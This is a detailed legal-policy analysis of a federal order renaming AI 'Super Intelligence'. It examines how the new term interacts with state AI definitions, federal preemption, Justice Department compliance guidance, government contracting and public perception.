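Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, with a definition much like the one Texas later adopted. The act never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, legislators postponed it to June 2026, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Colorado still uses the older term "artificial intelligence" in another 2026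 law, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act.

### What "infers" and "autonomy" change

| | Title 15 | California | Texas | Colorado, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence system | Automated decision-making technology |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
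| How the system works | Builds models from what it perceives and uses "model inference" | Can "infer from the input" how to generate outputs | "infers from the inputs" how to generate outputs | "uses computation" on personal data |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Any that can influence an environment | The same three and "content", as examples | Rankings, scores, predictions and other information used in a decision about a person |
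| Autonomy | Not mentioned | "varies in its level of autonomy" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The California and Texas definitions clearly cover two kinds of system that Title 15 may not. Image generators count because California's definition doesn't list specific kinds of output and Texas's includes content. Agents that pursue goals nobody gave them also count, because both definitions allow implicit objectives.

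The effect of "infers" is less clear. Title 15 also mentions inference, but it requires the system to abstract a model from its perceptions as well. California and Texas require only that the system infer how to produce its output. A hospital program that diagnoses infections by applying several hundred rules that doctors wrote would fail the Title 15 test because it builds no model, but a lawyer could argue that it infers a diagnosis from the patient's symptoms.

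The California committee described inference more narrowly, as applying what a machine had learned in training, which it thought "fundamentally separates AI from non-AI computer functions". A court that followed the committee would exclude the hospital program. The history of the Texas act suggests a broader reading. As introduced, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* limited AI systems to machine learning and related technologies that train statistical models on data. Legislators then dropped that limit, perhaps to cover other techniques too.

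The phrase about autonomy probably excludes nothing. The OECD wrote that AI systems differ from one another in their autonomy, while California's "a system that varies" literally means one system whose autonomy goes up and down. A company should still fail if it argues that its tool is not AI because the tool's small amount of autonomy never changes. The committee added the phrase to match international definitions and wrote that AI at every level of autonomy should be covered. The phrase also makes it hard to argue that a tool stops being AI when a person checks its output. Texas omits the phrase, but it sets no minimum level of autonomy either.

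### A résumé-ranking tool under five definitions

An employer receives 5,000 applications for a job. Software that a vendor trained on records of past hires scores each résumé, and a recruiter reads the top 50. A cheaper product adds up points the recruiter assigned, such as five for a nursing licence and one for each year of experience. The table includes a fifth law, Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, because it started from "generative artificial intelligence", meaning roughly a system that is trained on data, interacts with people, and produces unscripted output like a person's.

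| Definition | Software trained on past hires | Fixed points typed in by the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Title 15, and therefore SI | Yes | No, because it builds no model |
| California | Yes | Probably not |
| Texas | Yes | Doubtful |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes | Yes, unless it is a simple spreadsheet |
| Utah, as enacted in 2024 | No, if it produces only scores | No |

Colorado's definition is the only one that clearly covers both products. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that uses computation on personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. It excludes calculators, spell-checkers, spam filters, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. The law would therefore exempt a plain spreadsheet in which the recruiter kept the points, but it would cover a web application that did the same arithmetic.

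Under Colorado's law the tool must also "materially influence" the decision, which it can do by ranking people. A ranking that keeps 4,950 résumés away from the recruiter surely does. The employer must then tell applicants that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe in plain language what part it played. The applicant can ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable, and can correct wrong personal data but not the score. How easily a tool meets the "materially influence" test may still change, because the attorney general's draft rules contain a presumption about it. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that the final rules should limit this presumption to the standard in the statute.

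California's definition of AI covers the trained software, but the employer's duties come from other laws. If a state agency used the software, the state's technology department would have to list it in an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. A private employer has to check new privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply mainly to businesses with revenue above about $28 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, and only when a tool "substantially replaces" human decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A decision counts as human only if a reviewer analyzes the output and other relevant information. The recruiter does that for at most 50 applicants, so the regulations probably cover the rejection of the others.

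The trained software is also an AI system in Texas, but this does little for job applicants. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 551. General Provisions* (2025), the act's definitions section, excludes anyone acting in an employment context from the term "consumer," so the act's consumer protections do not cover applicants. The act does forbid using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, but unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. Colorado does not use the term "AI" but requires more of the employer than Texas does.

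### California keeps the old name

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-10-26 on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the naming order. The governor's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), carried the line "Signs executive order declaring the obvious" and described the order as "permanently declaring" that the technology would be called artificial intelligence in California. IBTimes UK's *Newsom Fires Back at Trump's AI Rebrand* (2026) reported that Newsom called the federal rebrand "bullshit" and had told state agencies to keep using the older term.

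Newsom's order changes very little in law. The federal naming order never applied to California's agencies, and the state's statutes would still use "artificial intelligence" without Newsom's order. The announcement also presents his order as a way "to actually define" the term, which the legislature had already done in 2024. "Permanently" is an exaggeration too, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and a later governor can revoke the order. In practice, the order tells state employees which term to write when federal paperwork uses the other one.

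A state may also adopt the federal name. Florida did so with the Gulf in 2025, when its legislature wrote "Gulf of America" into state statutes. A governor could put SI into state documents with an order like Newsom's, but the state's AI statutes would keep their wording until legislators amended them.

### Why the naming order does not bind the states

Trump supervises the federal agencies to which he addressed the naming order, but not state officials. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. The clause does not mention executive orders, so an order can override state law only if it rests on power from the Constitution, a statute or a treaty. In *Old Dominion Branch v. Austin* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a presidential order on federal labor relations, which Congress had authorised, limited what state libel law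 could punish. The naming order contains nothing meant to override state law.

The leading case on a president's attempt to direct the states is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because American officials had not told them they could contact their consulate. In 2005, President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to carry out the ruling. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, who was on death row, and the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind the state. If a president could not by himself make Texas courts comply with an international judgment, he can hardly make the state use a new name for AI on its websites.

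Congress couldn't order the change either. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on gun buyers, because Congress may not conscript state and local officers. A statute telling state officials to write "Super Intelligence" in their own documents would be unconstitutional for the same reason. Congress could offer states money on the condition that they use the term, as it did when it tied some highway funds to a drinking age of 21. But the power to attach conditions belongs to Congress, so an agency would need authority from a statute to make a state's grant depend on the words the state uses.

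### What a federal override would have to define

Congress can override state rules on what private companies do, a power lawyers call preemption. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The order could not repeal those laws, so agencies have to persuade judges to strike them down. Newsday reported in spring 2026 that the White House had published a policy framework on AI for Congress to consider. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state rules for AI developers are one form an override could take.

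Any such law would need to define carefully what it took away from the states. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court said judges should read an explicit preemption clause by its plain wording, without presuming that Congress meant to preserve state law. A clause that blocked state laws on "Super Intelligence" without defining the term would lead to years of litigation, because state laws don't use it and its ordinary meaning is far narrower than its official one.

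If the clause gave SI its Title 15 meaning, Congress would have displaced Colorado's rules for the software trained on past hires but not for the tool that adds up typed-in points. Oddly, the employer with the cruder product would have more duties. If SI meant only the most capable models, Colorado's rules would survive for both products, unless the vendor had built its ranking software on one of those models. In that case, two tools that gave applicants identical scores could fall under different governments' rules. California could also keep its rules for systems that fit its own definition but not the federal one, such as some agents that set their own goals.

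Congress could avoid much of this by writing the clause around what a state law regulates, whatever the state calls it. The clause's reach would also depend on the words that link state laws to AI. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempts state laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes and services, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court held that the act stopped states from using their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. By the same reasoning, a clause that displaced state laws "relating to" AI might remove Colorado's rules on automated decisions, even though they never mention AI. To save those rules, Congress would need an express exception for laws on hiring, lending or insurance that apply whatever software a company uses.

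If Congress renamed the term in Title 15, a state law that defined AI by citing section 9401 would have the same broken cross-reference as the CHIPS and Science Act. Many state courts are reluctant to let later federal amendments change a state statute, so state legislators would have to decide whether to restore the old wording in their own code or adopt the new. California and Texas wrote their definitions into their own codes, so a change to Title 15 would not affect them.

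Congress could also require companies to use particular words. Federal law already bars states from requiring nutrition labels that differ from the national one. A similar law on automated hiring could require a Denver employer to use "Super Intelligence" in its notices to applicants, while Colorado could still call the same software automated decision-making technology on its own website.

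## What do mixed names do to compliance and government buying?

No federal rule requires private companies to write "Super Intelligence", but they have to read federal documents that use the term, and some sell to the agencies that write them. By early December 2026 the observable effects were modest. Reporters were adding translations to official quotations, and searches for the old term had begun to miss official announcements. Lawyers predict more serious trouble for compliance programs and contracts, but the main warnings date from the first three days after Trump signed the naming order.

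### One technology, two vocabularies

Dickey expects organizations to see "SI" in material from federal agencies while "AI" remains in statutes, state laws, contracts, vendor questionnaires and their own policies. She thinks their practical task is to manage two vocabularies that may describe the same systems in some settings but not in all. Wiley says international industry standards may also diverge from federal usage, which matters to a company that sells in several countries and follows one standard everywhere.

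Some of the compliance work is just matching one term to another. A bank with an "AI policy" can add a line saying that the policy also covers anything a federal agency calls SI, and leave the rest unchanged.

The line "SI means AI" may be untrue, because the bank may have its own definition of AI, the naming order defines SI by Title 15, and the state where the bank operates may use a third definition. An employee who reads the line will assume that all three cover the same software and stop checking. A company that only changes the wording may therefore end up worse informed than one that does nothing.

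### What the Justice Department asks of companies

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to judge the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The announcement (Department of Justice, 2026) called the technology "Super Intelligence" or "SI" throughout and never used the term "artificial intelligence".

*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) paraphrases a footnote in the memorandum as tying SI to the technologies and systems "previously covered" by the Title 15 definition, along with their rapidly advancing capabilities. "Previously" is misleading, because Title 15 still covers them. The phrase about capabilities probably adds nothing, since a capability belongs to a system, and that system must first meet the definition.

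Blanche created no new legal duties and prescribed no particular technology or method of keeping records. He set out principles for prosecutors, and several of them bear on how a company runs its software:

- Using SI doesn't change the elements of a crime. A system's unexpected behavior does not by itself make the company guilty, and handing a task to a system doesn't protect anybody either.
- Weak controls don't normally prove criminal intent, though the Bank Secrecy Act is among the exceptions. Misconduct doesn't prove that the controls were weak.
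- Prosecutors should ask what the company allowed a system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls suited the risk. Telling a system to "follow the law" is not enough.
- The company's records should "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and knew, and of what the system did.

The principle about records is probably the most demanding for companies. Robinson gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier's contract, emails the other side and books the order overnight, with no employee at work. If that deal led to an investigation, prosecutors would want to know whether someone independent could reconstruct each step, including steps on other companies' systems. Blanche singled out "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the model's provider stores neither prompts nor answers. Many companies choose it to protect privacy,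 but prosecutors are now to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence.

A company has good reason to follow guidance that doesn't bind it, because the Department of Justice (2024) uses its assessment of a company's compliance program to decide the form of a prosecution or settlement, the size of the penalty and any continuing duties to report. That practice is set out in the department's 2024 compliance guidance, which the new memorandum supplements. Under the memorandum, prosecutors may credit a program that gives SI appropriate attention "even if it fails to prevent misconduct" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

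### Two Justice Department definitions

The 2024 guidance also covers AI, but it doesn't use the Title 15 definition. According to the law firm Benesch, the department took its definition from OMB's 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, whose definition comes from the 2019 defense one. The department also kept OMB's instruction that a system can count as AI whether or not it is autonomous (reproduced in Mondaq, 2024). A prosecutor who reads the 2024 guidance and the 2026 memorandum together, as Blanche intends, therefore has two definitions of AI.

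The two definitions differ most awkwardly over an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it. The 2024 definition easily covers such an agent, but the Title 15 definition may not, even though this is the kind of system most likely to cause an investigation.

The company would gain very little by arguing that the agent falls outside Title 15's definition of SI. Fraud is a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses, and the department's general questions about compliance programs apply to every company. The argument would spare the company only the questions written for SI, and a prosecutor could ask most of those anyway.

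The bigger practical risk is that a company decides the guidance isn't meant for it. Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) described SI as the department's "term for advanced AI". That is a natural way to read the name, but it misreads the footnote. A hospital group that uses a modest trained model to choose billing codes might read the summary, conclude that it has no advanced AI, and assume the memorandum is only for technology companies.

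Blanche may have strengthened that impression by referring companies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a source of good practice, because its commitments concern frontier models. The hospital group has to work out for itself how much of the accord suits billing software. But Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward described the guidance as encouraging adoption by companies "big and small", so he was not thinking only of frontier developers.

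### Which task force?

Blanche issued the memorandum with the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from the White House Super Intelligence Force that Jay Clayton leads. Trump announced the White House group on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) named Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

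The Justice Department launched its task force on 5 November under Woodward and another of its officials, Stephen Weiss. Clayton chairs the separate White House force. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Blanche looked forward to a partnership with "SI Force Chair Jay Clayton". According to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026), the department's group coordinates its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is its main link to the White House force. Giella mentioned a task force under Clayton that had issued compliance guidance, and seems to have confused the two forces.

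The Super Intelligence Task Force is separate from the department's older *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which the attorney general set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. A state attorney general would deal with the litigation group, and a company suspected of fraud with the newer one. But anyone who knows that the government replaced "AI" with "SI" in September could reasonably conclude that the newer group is the older one renamed.

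### One lender, four documents

A hypothetical mortgage lender in Denver makes federally insured loans. It uses a trained model to score applicants, hand-written rules that automatically reject some applications, and a software assistant that drafts emails to customers. In 2023 the lender adopted a policy on "generative AI tools" because its managers were worried about chatbots.

| Document | Its term | Trained scoring model | Hand-written rejection rules | Email assistant |
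|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department memorandum, 2026 | Super Intelligence | Yes | No, they build no model | Very probably |
| Justice Department guidance, 2024 | Artificial intelligence | Yes | Probably not, on OMB's reading | Yes |
| Colorado's law, from 2027 | Automated decision-making technology | Yes | Yes, unless they are a simple spreadsheet | No, if it plays no part in decisions about applicants |
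| The lender's own policy | Generative AI tools | No | No | Yes |

The two federal documents use different names but cover nearly the same systems. The larger gaps are between the federal documents and Colorado's, and between all of them and the lender's policy, which leaves out the scoring model. A prosecutor or a rejected applicant would probably ask about that model first. The lender had this problem before the naming order, and changing "AI" to "SI" in its policy wouldn't fix it.

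The lender would do better to list its tools and record which documents cover each one. If an agency changes its vocabulary, the lender then has to change little more than a column heading. The main work is classifying each tool once, which is necessary whatever term the agency uses.

### When a wrong answer costs money

If an employee of this lender read "SI" in its technical sense and wrote on a federal form that the lender didn't use it, the answer would be false in the official sense. Companies that make false statements to get federal money can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss. Blanche's memorandum refers to that act in a footnote.

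An honest misunderstanding should protect the lender. The act punishes people who make false claims "knowingly", which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of charging government health programs more than their "usual and customary" prices. The companies replied that the phrase was ambiguous and a reasonable person could have read it their way. A unanimous Supreme Court held that whether they acted knowingly depended on what they themselves believed. If they believed their claims were false, they could not escape liability by pointing to a reading they had not held at the time.

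Under that rule, the employee who had never heard of the official meaning is fairly safe, but a compliance officer who had read the footnote and answered no because the word was ambiguous enough to allow it would not be. The government would also have to show that the answer was material, meaning it could have influenced the payment.

### One purchase, from solicitation to contract

The same ambiguity can enter a government contract. Wiley expects agencies to write "SI" in solicitations (invitations to bid) while the rules governing the purchase still refer to AI. Suppose that in January 2027 a benefits agency asks for "an SI system" to sort letters from claimants. The winning product contains a trained model that reads the letters and a scheduler that searches for the best interview slots using rules and penalty scores that engineers set by hand.

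An agency's duties before bidding don't depend on what it calls the product. M-25-22, OMB's buying memorandum, still relies on the 2019 defense definition and applies to solicitations issued since the autumn of 2025. Holland & Knight (2025) tells contractors to expect a preference for American-made AI, along with terms on data rights, moving data to another supplier, and avoiding dependence on one vendor. A purchasing officer who writes "SI" on the cover still has to include those terms. The name change affects OMB's December 2025 memorandum on large language models even less, because that memorandum applies to a named kind of model.

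A supplier that can see an unclear term in a solicitation should ask about it before bids close. In *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007), the company that ran the ferries to Alcatraz lost the contract to a rival, then complained that the National Park Service should have applied a wage law to the work. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for government contracts, held that the company had waited too long, because it could have objected to the solicitation before bids closed. An undefined "SI" is an obvious term to ask about. If the agency answers by amending the solicitation, its answer becomes part of the contract.

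A supplier that kept quiet could hardly claim later that it had expected to provide a machine more intelligent than any human. The government published the naming order in the *Federal Register*, and by statute publication there counts as notice to everyone the order affects. Judges also read contract terms in context, and an agency would not need a superintelligence to sort letters.

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of long-term contracts through which other agencies order commercial products. In March 2026 it published for comment a draft clause called "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". The clause would bar suppliers from training models on government data, require them to use American AI systems, and give them 72 hours to report security incidents. It would also override conflicting terms in a supplier's commercial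 license. The draft uses "AI" and predates the naming order by six months. The clause binds a supplier only if some version of it is in that supplier's contract.

Suppose the letter-sorting contract has a clause of this kind that uses the 2019 defense definition of AI, while the specification calls the product SI "as defined in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)". A fault in the scheduler then exposes claimants' addresses. The scheduler is probably not SI under Title 15, but it could well be AI under the fifth part of the 2019 definition. Whether the supplier had to report the fault within 72 hours depends on which definition governs the reporting duty.

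The supplier has to report the incident even though the faulty part was not SI. The reporting duty is in the clause, so the clause's definition governs it. The specification's definition of SI only describes the product the agency wanted. Judges try to read a contract as a consistent whole, and they can do that here because one contract can use two terms with different meanings.

An order-of-precedence clause matters only when two parts of a contract really conflict. The traditional version for negotiated contracts ranks them as follows:

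1. The schedule, which lists what the government is buying and at what price, apart from the specifications.
2. Representations and other instructions.
3. Contract clauses.
4. Other documents, exhibits and attachments.
5. The specifications.

If the specification had said that "AI" throughout the contract had its Title 15 meaning, it would have contradicted the clause. The clause would have taken precedence because it ranks third and the specification fifth. The traditional version for commercial products also puts the specification last, but it ranks special additions to the contract, including software licenses, ahead of most of the standard terms. An overhaul of the federal buying rules, begun in 2025, has been rewriting the standard clauses, so a supplier needs to check the version in its own contract.

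| What the documents say | Which definition governs |
|---|---|
| Specification defines SI; clause defines AI | Each governs its own passages |
| Specification says SI without defining it; clause defines AI | The clause for its own duties; probably Title 15 for the specification |
| Specification and clause define AI differently for the whole contract | The clause, under the traditional order |
| Contract says only SI; a statute puts a duty on the agency for AI | The statute, for the agency's duty |

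The prediction in the second row is the weakest. A court might instead decide that the parties meant the same thing by both terms and apply the clause's definition throughout. If both readings were reasonable and the ambiguity wasn't obvious when the supplier bid, judges would usually choose the supplier's reading, because the government wrote the text.

When an agency buys through the GSA catalog, it places an order under a contract that GSA negotiated earlier. If the two conflict, the contract controls under the standard ordering clause, so an order for "SI" can't change an AI clause in the contract. GSA would have to modify the contract, which it does by sending all its schedule suppliers the same amendment to accept.

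Courts occasionally add a missing clause to a government contract. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army cancelled a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, though the contract lacked the usual clause allowing it to do so. The Court of Claims read the clause in because regulations with the force of law required it. If an agency dropped a mandatory AI clause while updating its vocabulary, a court might restore it. The rule wouldn't apply to terms that rest only on an OMB memorandum, because a memorandum to agencies is not that kind of regulation.

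A contract can avoid these problems with one sentence providing that "Super Intelligence" and "SI" have whatever meaning the contract gives "artificial intelligence". The officer then obeys the president in the new text, and the supplier has a single definition to follow.

### Counting contracts by keyword

Changing the name affects searches even if it changes nobody's obligations. For example, a compliance officer with a news alert for "artificial intelligence" would have missed the Justice Department's announcement of its compliance guidance. J News Network's story on the task force, which was produced automatically from a press release, used the new wording without mentioning the old.

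This invented example shows how mixed names could distort a spending audit. An agency signs 100 contracts for AI in the year before the naming order and 100 in the year after. The first 100 all use "AI". Of the second 100, 60 use only "SI", 25 use both terms and 15 use only "AI". In the second year the agency also signs 100 contracts unrelated to AI that contain the letters "SI".

| Search of the second year's contracts | Found | Relevant | Relevant contracts missed |
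|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| "SI" | 185 | 85 | 15 |
| Either | 200 | 100 | 0 |

An auditor who searched only for "AI" would find 100 contracts in the first year and 40 in the second, and might report that buying had fallen by 60 percent when it hadn't changed. A search for either abbreviation would find all the contracts, but half the results would be irrelevant, and someone would have to read them.

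Searching for the full names works better if each drafter spelled the name out at least once. The auditor should also search for "superintelligence" as one word, since journalists and lawyers have already written the official name that way and some purchasing officers will too. The real proportions could be much better than these, especially if most agencies print both terms.

People who request documents face the same difficulty. A journalist making a request under the Freedom of Information Act would be wise to list both names, even though the law requires agencies to make a reasonable search. But if prosecutors investigating a company demanded its records on "SI" and defined it by Title 15, the company could not reply that the term doesn't appear in its files. Its lawyers would have to search for the words its employees use, including product names.

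### The other meanings of "SI"

Many real contracts resemble the unrelated ones in the hypothetical count, because the government was already using "SI" for at least three other things.

| Meaning of "SI" | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| System and Information Integrity | NIST's catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53 |
| Special intelligence | Markings on classified documents |
| International System of Units | Science, engineering and trade, including NIST's own guides |

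Security controls are the most likely source of confusion in contracts. NIST's catalog groups them into 20 families with two-letter codes, and "SI" is the code for system and information integrity. SI-2 covers fixing flaws, SI-3 malicious code and SI-4 monitoring. Federal agencies must choose controls from this catalog for their systems, and cloud companies that sell to them must show that they meet many of the same controls. A security plan for a chatbot may now contain a heading such as "SI controls", which could mean the integrity family or every safeguard on the chatbot. A contractor that misreads the heading might document the wrong controls.

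In classified work, "SI" stands for special intelligence, a category that mainly protects intelligence gathered from intercepted communications. A document might be marked "TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN", where "NOFORN" means that no foreigner may see it. The double slashes make the marking hard to mistake, but "SI" is riskier in ordinary sentences. If an intelligence agency advertised for engineers to work on Super Intelligence and added "SI access required", applicants couldn't tell whether they needed permission to use a model or clearance to read intercepts. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the marking system and also chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

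The oldest of the three is the system of metres, kilograms and seconds. The General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body in charge of units, adopted the name in 1960, and "SI" abbreviates the French *Système international d'unités*. Congress uses the system's full name in the Metric Conversion Act, which is in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. The naming order takes its definition of AI from the same title. NIST publishes both the security controls and the American guides to these units, and its draft "SI Risk Management Framework" uses the abbreviation in a third sense.

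Context will make the meaning of "SI" clear in most cases, such as when it refers to metric units. The old abbreviation was ambiguous too: at the Department of Agriculture, "AI" has long meant avian influenza, so the new name may make some of that department's memos clearer. Where confusion would matter, as in a security plan or a job notice, officials can write "Super Intelligence" in full without disobeying the order.

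## Does the name change what the public understands?

The name probably changes what the public understands, but the evidence so far is mostly indirect. Experiments with older names show that people judge the same software differently depending on what researchers call it. In polling, Americans prefer "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", but a preference doesn't show what they think either term means.

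### The same software under different names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with native English speakers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". They got no description of the software and rated its qualities from the term alone.

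"Artificial intelligence" suggested more ability than "algorithm", "machine learning" or "automated system", and something harder to control than "computer", "computer program" or even "robot". People were also more inclined to attribute human traits, such as having intentions, to "artificial intelligence" than to things described by most of the other terms. The choice of term accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 18 percent in how competent it seemed and 11 percent in how complex it seemed.

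Participants also compared the software with a person at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The name made no detectable difference to these ratings. On a five-point scale, no term's rating differed from that of "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points, while the best-rated and worst-rated tasks were about 1.8 points apart. The researchers suspect that the comparison led people to group all the terms together as "not a human".

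In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker named Chris. In one version, a decision-maker assigned him to check a machine part in a factory. In the other, it evaluated his work at a call center from recordings of his calls. Within each version, the researchers changed only what the decision-maker was called, using six of the ten terms and, for comparison, "a manager".

People thought the decision was fairer, and trusted it more, when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted a "robot" more. The name mattered most at the call center, where average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.60 to 5.28 in the factory. No name was best for every task. "Sophisticated statistical model" had the best ratings for judging Chris and the worst for assigning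 him work. So a name that makes software sound more capable doesn't necessarily make people trust it more.

Langer and colleagues did this work more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and they did not test the term "super intelligence." More than three-quarters of the participants lived in the United Kingdom and only 3 or 4 percent in the United States. The groups were small, with roughly 40 people for each term or combination of term and story. The researchers measured what people said about software, not whether they would rely on it.

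They expect a name to matter less once people know something specific about a system, such as how often it is right. If so, "Super Intelligence" would have little effect on people who use a chatbot every day. It would have more effect on people who get a letter about software they have never seen, such as a loan applicant who reads that "SI" scored the application and has little except the name to go on.

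### What the polls measured

In the clearest poll on the renaming, by YouGov, 53 percent of respondents called "artificial intelligence" the better term, 9 percent preferred "super intelligence" and 38 percent chose neither (Lawler 2026, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*). The poll was one of the daily questions that the company puts to "a large sample of panelists" on most weekdays, according to YouGov's *Daily results*. Lawler doesn't give the number of respondents or the exact question, but a 44-point gap is too large to blame on sampling error.

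YouGov dated the question 28 September, six days after Trump announced the name at the United Nations and the day before he signed the naming order. Many respondents had probably just heard of it, and opinion may have shifted since. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) reported a count by the CNN analyst Harry Enten, in which "artificial intelligence" led in Google searches in all 50 states during the previous month. Searches are a weak guide to preference, because people look up unfamiliar words as well as words they use. Still, if the new name had entered everyday speech, it would probably have led in at least one state.

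The president's own poll, in which "super" beat "superior", drew more than 50,000 votes, but it can't be compared with YouGov's because his followers chose whether to take part. A random sample of 1,000 people usually gets within about three points of the truth, but adding more volunteers doesn't fix an unrepresentative sample. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt, who then won 46 of the 48 states.

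The poll also had no option to keep "artificial", so voters who wanted that could only abstain. Trump had already changed course once during the polling, after some religious followers objected to "supreme", according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026). The result shows which of two replacements his supporters preferred, but not whether the country wanted a replacement.

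The YouGov result has its own weakness, because some respondents may have been giving their opinion of Trump rather than of the name. In a Quinnipiac University poll quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), 25 percent of voters were satisfied with his approach to AI and 58 percent were dissatisfied. A question that mentions a name he has promoted loudly for a week can't easily separate opinions of the name from opinions of him.

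### Does "artificial" make the technology sound fake?

Trump argues that it does. After signing the order, he said the old name made the technology sound like a hoax, according to Lawler. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended both the new name and Trump's reasons for it in a Bloomberg interview on 14 October, Hendrix notes. Nvidia sells the chips that most of the industry runs on, so Huang has a commercial interest in a flattering name, though that doesn't make him wrong.

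Specialists have had similar doubts about the word. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, complained in 1969 that "artificial" suggested something sham. His own group had preferred phrases such as "complex information processing". But he thought the name was here to stay, and that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it", a remark that eNCA quotes.

There is little sign that the old name leads people to think the technology is fake or feeble. In the first Langer experiment, "artificial intelligence" was among the terms that people associated with the most ability. YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 adult US citizens in July how AI compared with humans at three kinds of question:

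| Kind of question | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Needs factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Needs complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Needs creativity | 25% | 37% |

People who gave these answers do not think AI is a hoax, but they may still underrate the best systems, as the White House also argues. The strongest models have improved quickly, and some respondents may have been thinking of older or weaker ones. Respondents who use AI a lot were more likely to call it better than humans at all three, which suggests that experience shapes people's estimates, though people who already rated it highly may use it more. A new name seems a poor way to get people to stop underrating the best models, because the government applies it to weak systems too.

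A new name might also make people like the technology more. Lawler and his Axios colleague Walker both link the change to the backlash against AI and data centers. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told the news agency AFP, whose article eNCA ran, that expecting a new name to turn opinion around was "wishful thinking". If "artificial" already frightens people, he said, "super" sounds much more worrying.

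Trump thinks the old name makes people take the technology too lightly, while Dubé's remark assumes it makes them nervous. The experiments fit Dubé's assumption slightly better, since participants thought "artificial intelligence" was harder to control than a robot. But his remark is a marketer's judgment about a term those experiments didn't test, and the people who fight data centers are mostly worried about the buildings.

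### Does "super" overstate it?

In *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026), David Litt, a former speechwriter for President Obama, argues that the usual language already puts "far too much emphasis on intelligence, and far too little on artifice". The first experiment gives him some support, because people credited "artificial intelligence" with intentions more readily than they did a "computer program". Adding "super" may make this worse, but testing that would require an experiment that includes the word.

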